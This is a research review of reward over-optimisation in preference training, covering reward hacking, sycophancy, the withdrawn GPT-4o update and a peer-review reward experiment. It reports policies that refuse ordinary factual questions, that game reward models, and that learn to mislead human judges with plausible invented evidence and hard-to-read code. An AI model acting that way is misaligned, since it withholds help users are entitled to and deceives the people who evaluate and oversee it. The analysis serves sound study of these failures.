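The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula on batches of up to 1,000 texts, and it correctly predicted results for batches of 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

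Optimising against a reward model lowers the true quality of text only if the model's errors get worse among the texts that training makes more likely. Random error alone would shrink the gains but not reverse them. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, a text that scores one point higher is still half a point better on average. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies, and the policy apologised so persistently that training collapsed.

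Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

More recent experiments suggest that under a normal KL penalty, quality is more likely to stall than to collapse. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the covariance forecasts, reports experiments on policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using two larger reward models as the gold standard. By the end of training, the gold score had levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the gain in the score being optimised had no matching gain in the gold score.

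The policies learned different habits from different reward models. Neither reward model could distinguish true answers from false ones, but one gave higher scores to confident details and the other to signs of diligence. When asked about studies, laws and novels that don't exist, policies trained against the first invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained against the second did so 17% to 30% of the time, but they also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The starting policies had already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so the first reward model mostly preserved and worsened an existing fault.

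Sycophancy did not increase in any of these policies. Responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion scored about the same as those that didn't, so the covariance rule predicts little change. This result counts against any general claim that preference training makes models more sycophantic, since the effect depends on whether the reward model gives agreement higher scores.

### Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

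Developers usually have no gold score during training, so Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for warning signs inside the reward model. They train it to compress each text into a representation that keeps only what helps predict preferences. They then measure how far each new response lies from the starting policy's responses, allowing for how much those normally vary. The share of statistical outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as GPT-4 began to flag more responses as repetitive, off-target or overcautious. Developers can stop training at that point, or lower the reward for responses that lie further away.

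With Llama 2 7B on a general set of instructions, GPT-4 preferred this method's responses to those from a standard reward model with a KL penalty in 45.5% of cases, and preferred the standard model's in 17.4%. With Qwen2.5 7B on prompts about harm, the gap was smaller, at 33.9% to 27.1%. GPT-4 both identified the bad responses and judged the final ones, so the evidence isn't fully independent.

An outlier test would probably miss the loss of objections. Gentle reviews make up 40% of the base policy's output in the example, so a policy that produced only gentle reviews would produce no unusual texts. Detecting the change requires counting objections before and after training.

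Short trial runs can also mislead. In the forecasting experiments, Wang and colleagues predicted which edits to the reward model would most widen the gap between score and quality. Their ranking closely matched the observed order over steps 20 to 30 (a correlation of 0.94), but by steps 160 to 200 the observed order had largely reversed (−0.77). Three complete replacements of the reward model kept their order, so the reversal isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating the covariance at checkpoints during training.

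Another approach is to check some of the texts against a better judge during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues audited a random share of texts, replaced their scores with gold scores, and subtracted a penalty when the ordinary score had been far too high. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones when the average penalty was the same. Two other language models judged the final model better than the starting model in 71.4% of comparisons when 20% of texts were audited, 67.2% when 2% were audited, and 66.6% with no audits. A length penalty and a rule that took the lower of two reward models' scores both did worse than no audits, at 60.4% and 61.4%.

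*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that developers need to both limit how far the policy moves and reshape the reward, because neither method fixes the other's weakness. Audits do some of both, but they would take human experts a long time. A run of 600 steps with 512 texts each produces about 307,000 texts, and a 20% audit would cover some 61,000 of them. At the nine and a half minutes that scientists needed to check one criticism, the audit would take nearly 10,000 hours, even if each text contained only one criticism.

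## What preference training changes in text

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they optimise it against a reward. Comparing the finished assistant with the pretrained model therefore measures the combined effect of both stages. Studies can attribute a difference in the text to the reward by comparing the fine-tuned model's output before and after optimisation.

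### Gains in coverage and accuracy

Preference training can improve a text's substance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) fine-tuned models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 human choices between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on those choices, and optimised the fine-tuned models against it with PPO. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate the users' summaries.

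Judges also rated the summaries from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. A larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored higher than its imitating counterpart on coherence, accuracy and coverage of the post's important points, with the largest gain in coverage. Accuracy meant faithfulness to the post, and a summary with even one small unsupported statement could score at most 5 on it. The larger policy received the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitating model.

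The policy had also learned to write longer summaries, which makes good coverage easier. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over imitation. At equal lengths, people would still have preferred its summaries to the Reddit writers' about 65% of the time.

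The task suited human judges because a Reddit post is short enough to check a summary against. The researchers also trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Judges agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In an earlier project with looser supervision, judges liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

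The resulting reward model was sensitive to some important details. When someone had swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. The reward model was less reliable when a person had improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the shorter version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

The study can't show that training on a reward works better than imitation for the same human effort. The optimised policy drew on thousands of hours of careful judging, while the imitating model learned from summaries Reddit users had already written. Imitation might have done much better if the judges had spent those hours writing good summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues judged that too expensive to test.

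Newer models still gain from the preference stage. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with GRPO and a learned reward. On a general set of requests, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained model to the fine-tuned starting model in 82.2% of comparisons, or 72.7% after a correction for length. This is weaker evidence about substance than the older study provides, because the judge gave only an overall verdict.

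### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of the improvement from preference training comes only from longer text. They optimised 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of request. They sorted the texts by length into 20-token bins and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. If the reward rises only because the texts get longer, the gain within bins is zero.

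They also trained policies without a learned reward, scoring each text only by how close it came to a target length. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by language models simulating human judges.

| Requests | Average tokens before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
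| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% estimate is shaky because few texts from before and after training on the general questions had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the texts shorter, the figure was 15%. Even so, most of the gain in reward on these questions came from writing more.

The length-only policies are harder to interpret. On general questions, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and did almost as well as the one that averaged 230. Taking the longest of eight texts from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, so the simulated judges weren't judging on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages padding such as repetition, so a policy trained to write more has to add description instead. Length would then be a rough but usable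 proxy for detail, at least when the starting model's answers are too short.

Beyond some point, extra words seem to add very little value. When the researchers rescaled the reward during training, answers to general questions averaged 128 tokens, and the simulated judges preferred them to the 230-token answers 49% of the time. Authors would presumably want a larger improvement than that if they had to read a review twice as long.

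The effect persists in newer models, as Wang and Xiong's 9.5-point gap between raw and length-corrected win rates suggests. A length penalty narrowed the gap to 5.6 points and lowered the corrected win rate by less than two points, so developers can remove some of the length with little loss in performance.

Another comparison, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), traces the extra length to the labels. It used DPO to train on two sets of preferences, one in which GPT-4o chose the better answer and one in which a simple rule favoured the answer from the larger model. GPT-4o's choices led to answers about 200 characters longer on average. DPO's formula can also favour length when the preferred texts are long, because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, points to a variant called SimPO that averages over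 tokens instead.

### Confidence and hedging

The specific review of the memory-module paper includes the claim that the gain "may come from size alone". The word "may" is part of the review's substance because nobody has run the control experiment yet. A policy that dropped such words would generate reviews that present possible errors as established.

Not all reward models penalize hedging, although crowdworkers' tendency to overlook errors in assertive texts gives a reason to expect it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measured how closely one reward model's preferences followed surface features. The correlation was 0.34 with length but only 0.07 with the number of hedging words, so the model barely reacted to hedging and didn't penalize it. After further training on pairs in which the preferred answers hedged more, the correlation with hedging rose to 0.26.

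How a reward model scores expressions of uncertainty therefore seems to depend on its training data. This is consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which small policies learned opposite habits from two reward models, invention from one and evasion from the other. However, counting hedging words can't separate warranted doubt from evasion. Telling them apart would require checking whether a policy's hedged statements are wrong more often than its confident ones, both before and after training.

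Preference training has a more predictable effect on confidence in another sense, the probability that a policy gives to its own output. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that the standard objective concentrates probability on the preferred option, so the policy gives its wording high probability whether or not the answer is right. Because the objective itself causes this, it would happen even with a fine-tuned model that started out well calibrated. A policy can give 99% probability to the words "I'm not sure", so this kind of confidence is a poor indicator of hedging in the text.

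### Persuasion without correctness

A policy can also get better at defending wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. For reading questions, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers about a long passage and argue for its choice. They then optimised it with PPO against a reward model fitted to human judgements, either of arguments on this task or of general answers on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter coding model and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because student programmers in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

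Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged texts from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Correctness barely improved, but approval did:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
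| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes for reading-comprehension questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so the difference came from the texts rather than from less effort by the judges. Before training, the model often began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was plausible and the arguments were consistent. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students judging them had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

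Because training began from the fine-tuned model, imitation can't explain the change. Wen and colleagues also optimised policies directly for correctness, and these answered correctly more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came mainly from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The judges had only three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. They had to rely on the policy's argument, so the results apply best to readers who can't check the source properly. That includes many users and many of the people who supply preference judgements. A reviewer who knows the paper well should be harder to fool.

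The models in this experiment date from 2023, and current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these. The newer experiments with small policies found a similar gap between score and quality, but they had no human judges, so they can't show whether people would have approved the errors.

### Agreement and praise

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request, adding, for example, that the user had written the argument or really disliked it. Although the text was the same, the assistants were more positive when the user said they liked or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. An author who mentioned being proud of a paper would have received a less informative review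 from these assistants than one who didn't.

These were finished products, so comparing them doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 human choices between answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also raised the chance, and no single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points.

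The researchers also tested a reward model and crowdworkers on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model, which was used to train Claude 2, preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a reasonable preference for explanations, since the bare correction gave none. The model usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison favoured agreement, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 under a reward model and apparently hadn't done the same for the corrections.

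Optimising for a reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, its feedback shifted more with the user's opinion, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But using the same reward model for best-of-N selection among another model's answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

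Preference training is unlikely to have a single effect on flattery, because newer preference data reward agreement with the user differently from older data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta graded the answers in three datasets for agreement with the user, and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries, the shares were 15.8% and 14.3%. The datasets differed most where agreement was unwarranted. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2. A reward model fitted to the Chatbot Arena data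 could therefore teach flattery on such requests, while one fitted to Community Alignment could slightly discourage it.

### How much comes from supervised fine-tuning

Some open models come with saved copies from each stage of training, so researchers can test the effect of each stage directly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three such models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% is neutral. The third examines personal advice, including whether the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts a doubtful premise.

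| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
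| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. In personal advice, nearly all of the increase came before preference training. OLMo 3's score for agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of training on checkable answers, which used no preference judgements.

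These results are strong evidence that the preference stage didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these three models. Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models could have picked up a tendency to agree by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this.

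Their second argument is less convincing. They measured sycophancy using a direction in each model's internal state that tracks it, and found that the fine-tuning and preference data were about equally sycophantic per example, but that fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. But DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so the average level of sycophancy in the data matters little. The chosen answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three model families.

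That difference can matter even when the requests have nothing to do with agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, that DPO can pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote the preference data. It recommends pairing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by using a large pool of models, as Tülu 3 did. This might be why Tülu 3 gave in to pushback less often after DPO and OLMo 3 slightly more often, but two models are too few to tell.

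Agreement remains common in current models, whatever causes it. In the Meta experiments, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question, with no further training, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week by OpenAI's count. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. A change to the training reward contributed to this failure. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

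OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

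According to the same account, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The users' ratings had helped to train the model, so their approval was weak evidence that training had gone well, and the experts were a more independent check.

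OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including new data and changes to memory. OpenAI didn't publish a version trained without the thumbs-up reward, which would have isolated that reward's effect. Still, the episode is better evidence about large commercial models than the experiments on small ones. The three open models went through one fixed preference stage, while OpenAI changed the mix of rewards on a model that already worked acceptably. Preference training can have little effect on average and still do damage when a developer changes the weights of the rewards.

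### Variety

Preference training also tends to make a model's texts more alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, all of a model's sampled answers meant the same thing on 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This similarity can be good for factual questions, since most have one right answer, but it is a loss for stories or lists of research ideas.

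*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. It also found that some models start out more varied than the texts they are meant to resemble, so more variety is not always better. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) sensibly measures variety by dividing the variation among a model's answers to a prompt by the variation among people's answers to it.

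One cause is that training enlarges small majorities, as described earlier, and this effect is strong at the usual settings. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1. Suppose a policy uses two words equally often before training, and 60% of people prefer one of them. At a β of 0.1, the exact solution would use the preferred word 98% of the time.

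In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a further cause, summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Judges tend to prefer familiar text, meaning text to which a pretrained model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that reproduces their votes perfectly will also reproduce this preference.

The effect on variety follows from the exact solution. Suppose that, among equally good texts, the score rises by α times the logarithm of the base policy's probability. The trained policy's probability is then proportional to

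π_base(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

A base policy might give the heroine one common name in 10% of stories and each of 90 rarer names in 1%. If α is 0.1, readers choose a story with the common name over one with a rarer name 56% of the time, a barely noticeable preference. If β is also 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the common name's share rises to 0.01 / (0.01 + 90 · 0.0001), or 53%. Training often stops short of the exact solution, so the real change would probably be smaller.

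Whether this preference for familiar text is a bias depends on whether familiar text is better in other ways. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or fluency, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that deliberately improbable text is often defective, so judges may partly be avoiding bad writing. But that can't explain a preference between two ordinary names, and a reward model has no obvious way to separate the useful part of the preference from the rest.

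The narrowing persists in recent models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that training after pretraining made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much the same models favoured predictable writing as judges. This is mildly reassuring for developers who use language models to supply preference judgements, because training that narrows a model's writing doesn't necessarily narrow what it prefers as a judge.

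A loss of variety in feedback matters most when someone asks for several opinions. Suppose a paper has two serious flaws, a missing control and test data that leaked into training, and a policy mentions only one of them in each review. If 60% of its reviews mention the missing control and 40% the leak, five reviews will all miss the leak 8% of the time. If training shifts the split to 92% and 8%, they will all miss it 66% of the time. Each review may be as specific and accurate as before, so comparing single reviews from before and after training would not reveal the loss.

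## Weighting quality criteria: a peer review experiment

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained two peer review models on the same criteria, one with weights fitted to readers' votes and the other with equal weights. The vote-weighted model devoted a smaller share of its reviews to criticism, and the researchers concluded that human preferences "do not favor criticism". The readers' votes are weak evidence for this. The experiment is more useful for showing how weights can change a review in ways nobody intended.

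### Building the two models

The training data came from 16,800 reviews of about 5,500 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2020. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote reasoning traces for the reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna kept the top tenth of the reviews, about 1,700, as scored under equal weights, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to imitate them. They then trained that model twice with GRPO, once with each set of weights. Each run took 864 steps and about 100 hours on two large graphics processors.

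The reward combines nine scores. Eight are the shares of a review's sentences that fall into each of Severin and colleagues' eight categories, and the ninth is the review's METEOR score. Both sets of weights add up to nine, so every weight in the equal set is 1.

Much of the models' criticism came from the fine-tuning stage. The share of sentences containing criticism rose from 2.6% in the original model to 23.1% after it learned to imitate the selected reviews. Neither reward later changed that share by more than 8 percentage points. The equal weights also influenced both models, because those weights determined which reviews the starting policy learned from.

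### Whose votes set the weights

The votes came from a competition between reviewing systems that Taechoyotin, Wang and colleagues (*MAMORX*, 2024) ran to test their own system. Their system uses several language-model agents to examine a paper's text, figures and related literature. The researchers asked 13 graduate students for 140 judgements on reviews of 30 papers from two AI conferences. For 20 of the papers, the competition also included a human review. The students chose the review with the higher overall quality or called a tie.

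The weights are based on 130 of these votes, about ten per student, so the votes probably provide less information than 130 independent ones would. Nothing suggests that the students had written the papers, so resentment of harsh reviews probably doesn't explain their choices.

Taechoyotin and Acuna first fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which gave several criteria negative weights. They considered this implausible and switched to a version that allows for ties and keeps every weight at zero or above. This version gave METEOR a weight of 19.09, suggestions 0.33 and importance 0.23. The other six criteria, including criticism and praise, got exactly zero. The researchers then rescaled the weights and added a small constant so that no criterion would drop out of training. Criticism's weight of 0.01 in the final reward is that constant, so it doesn't reflect the votes.

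### What the fitted weights reward

The final vote-weighted reward is

8.67 · METEOR + 0.16 · suggestions + 0.11 · importance + 0.01 · (sum of the other six shares)

If a review went from having no critical sentences to having only critical sentences, its reward would rise by 0.01. An increase of 0.01/8.67 in METEOR, or about 0.001, would raise the reward by the same amount. For a 6,000-word paper, about six more words that match the manuscript could produce that increase.

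Copying therefore increases the reward greatly. The copied abstract in the earlier METEOR example, which scored 0.037, would receive 0.32 by itself, more than the average human review's total of 0.285. Pasting the abstract into the specific review of the memory-module paper would roughly triple that review's reward, from about 0.13 to 0.40. If the abstract has eight sentences, the share of critical sentences in the review would drop from a third to 9%.

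### How the reviews changed

The table gives the average scores on the ICLR papers. All but the last row are shares of sentences.

| Criterion | Fitted weight | Human reviews | Before GRPO | Vote-weighted | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.01 | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.169 | 0.310 |
| Examples | 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Importance and relevance | 0.11 | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.380 | 0.564 |
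| Materials and methods | 0.01 | 0.558 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| Praise | 0.01 | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.333 | 0.605 |
| Presentation and reporting | 0.01 | 0.189 | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.322 |
| Results and discussion | 0.01 | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.594 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.16 | 0.175 | 0.233 | 0.378 | 0.548 |
| METEOR | 8.67 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.034 |

The vote-weighted model's METEOR score nearly tripled, which accounts for about 90% of its gain in reward. Its share of critical sentences fell below that of the human reviewers, while the equal-weight model's share rose well above it.

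Taechoyotin and Acuna read some of the reviews and found the vote-weighted ones too long and redundant. Individual comments resembled the equal-weight model's, but the reviews as a whole were hard to understand. They attribute this to the heavy weight given to METEOR and consider the equal-weight model better. That is plausible, but they knew which model had written each review, and no blinded experts have checked their judgement.

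In one pair of sample reviews, the fitted reward gave a low score to a human review and a high score to the vote-weighted model's review of the same paper. The paper was about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. The human reviewer objected that passing a standard sanity check doesn't prove that a map explains the classifier's decision, and noted that the paper had no quantitative evaluation. The model's review called the paper "a solid submission", described the work as interesting several times, and asked for more theory and more comparisons. The researchers picked this pair for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

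The share of critical sentences can fall without any loss of criticism. If the starting policy writes 100 sentences, 23 of them critical, adding 37 uncritical sentences would reduce the share to 17%. The vote-weighted reviews were longer, and tripling the overlap with the manuscript probably took far more than 37% extra text. Authors may therefore have received as many critical sentences as before, or more, but spread through a lot of repetition. Counting the critical sentences per review would settle this, and counting distinct objections would be even better.

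The fall in criticism was also much smaller on papers from the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2017 and the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. There the share fell from 16.3% before GRPO to 15.2% with fitted weights, and rose to 27.3% with equal weights. This may be the fairer test, because the ICLR averages cover about as many papers as the whole dataset contains and so apparently include papers from training. The vote-weighted model's METEOR score again roughly tripled, from 0.047 to 0.152, so its tendency to repeat the manuscript seems more consistent across the two sets of papers than its loss of criticism.

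The weight on criticism can't explain the loss by itself, because praise had the same weight of 0.01 and its share rose from 26.3% to 33.3% on the ICLR papers. The covariance rule suggests that this happened because sentences that restate a paper's contribution or call its problem important raise METEOR or the importance score, and these sentences are more likely to contain praise than criticism. The two models differ in all nine weights, so the experiment can't separate these effects. Training several policies that differ only in the weight on criticism would do so.

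### Do the votes show a dislike of criticism?

Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest that readers see criticism as a net negative, and they write in their abstract that the fitted reward "penalizes" features of strong reviews. But the final reward gives almost no weight to criticism, and it couldn't have penalized criticism because the fitting method ruled out negative weights. With that restriction, the fit can't show whether readers dislike criticism or just don't care about it.

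The researchers tried six fits, and the results for criticism vary widely. In the table, F1 measures how well each fit's final weights predicted votes held out from that fit, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Criticism, as fitted | Criticism, final | METEOR, final | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | −0.20 | 0.66 | 2.34 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary, most weights shrunk to zero | −0.04 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 0.41 |
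| With ties, no negative weights (chosen) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 8.67 | 0.57 |
| The same on rescaled scores | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.42 | 0.47 |
| Constrained optimisation | 0.79 | 1.50 | 3.63 | 0.46 |
| The same with a penalty on large weights | 0.49 | 1.41 | 3.70 | 0.44 |

METEOR has the highest weight in every row. Criticism has the second highest in the last two rows and almost none in three others.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives the most direct support for a dislike of criticism, with a weight of −0.20, but the effect is tiny. With that weight, a review made up entirely of critical sentences would beat an otherwise identical one with no criticism 45% of the time. If the difference were a more realistic 10 percentage points, the more critical review would win 49.5% of the time. The same fit gave praise −0.11 and examples −0.74, so if it shows that readers dislike criticism, it also shows that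 they dislike praise and strongly dislike examples. The version that shrank most weights to zero is slightly better evidence, since criticism was the only criterion it left with a negative weight.

Converting the fitted weights to final weights adds another problem. For each fit, the researchers subtracted the lowest weight from all nine and then rescaled them. In the ordinary fit, the lowest weight was −0.74, for the examples category, so criticism's weight rose from −0.20 to 0.54, and then to 0.66 after rescaling. Subtracting a negative weight from all nine adds a bonus for every category a sentence fits, and here it lowered the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.33. The chosen fit was unaffected because its lowest weight was already zero.

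Constrained optimisation provides weaker evidence in favour of criticism than it seems to, because the reported weights don't match the described method. Taechoyotin and Acuna say the method allows no negative weights and caps their total at 1, but the weights they report before adjustment include −0.24 for presentation and add up to about 4. They must have run a different procedure, so it is unclear exactly what the weight of 1.50 means.

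Choosing the fit that best predicted the votes is reasonable. But with 130 votes, the gap between F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.46 amounts to roughly 14 correct predictions, if F1 behaves like accuracy. Choosing the best of six methods on the same votes also makes the winner look better than it would on new ones. The votes are some evidence for the chosen fit, but they don't rule out a substantial weight on criticism.

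### What else could produce these weights

The competition compared only a few systems, so any feature of the winning system's reviews could look like something readers want. MAMORX came first, and another multi-agent system, presumably MARG-S, came second. On the ACL and NeurIPS papers, these two had METEOR scores of 0.067 and 0.050, compared with 0.029 for human reviewers. Only 5.4% and 2.7% of their sentences contained criticism, compared with 16.1% for human reviewers. If the students liked MAMORX for its comments on figures or its literature search, a regression on these nine criteria would attribute that preference to METEOR and could make criticism look unhelpful.

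Length could also explain METEOR's high weight. The fit had no term for length, and METEOR rises with length as long as a review is much shorter than the paper. The graduate students may have preferred longer reviews, as experienced reviewers did when Goldberg and colleagues showed them padded ones. Taechoyotin and Acuna favor a more charitable explanation, that readers value comments closely tied to the paper. The votes are consistent with both explanations, and a developer should want to know which is right before giving METEOR 96% of the total weight.

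Even with a perfect fit, criticism could matter to readers and still get a weight near zero. Suppose readers reject any review that raises no objections but don't care how many it raises beyond the first. If nearly every review in the data has at least one, a linear fit will show almost no relationship between criticism and votes. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, proved that when preferences aren't linear and some combinations of scores are much more common than others, the less important of two criteria can even get the larger weight. They also cite interviews about who should receive donated kidneys, in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

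Kitch and Shah propose a more flexible method that assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. This assumption is sensible for soundness or novelty, and it would justify banning negative weights. It is less safe for the share of critical sentences, since a review can have too many. Their method also learns from overall ratings instead of pairwise votes, and 130 votes on nine criteria would probably be too few for such a flexible method.

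The criterion mixes good and bad criticism. If readers reward a fatal objection and resent a complaint about comma placement, the two effects can cancel out and leave a weight of zero. Responses to the AAAI-26 trial of AI reviewing are consistent with this. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews' largest advantage on any of the nine questions. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points. In written comments, they most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into usable advice on revision.

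The survey is evidence against a general dislike of criticism, but it doesn't rule one out, because its respondents volunteered, knew which reviews came from AI, and weren't choosing between two reviews. A more direct test would show readers two equally long versions of the same review, one with a valid objection and one without it.

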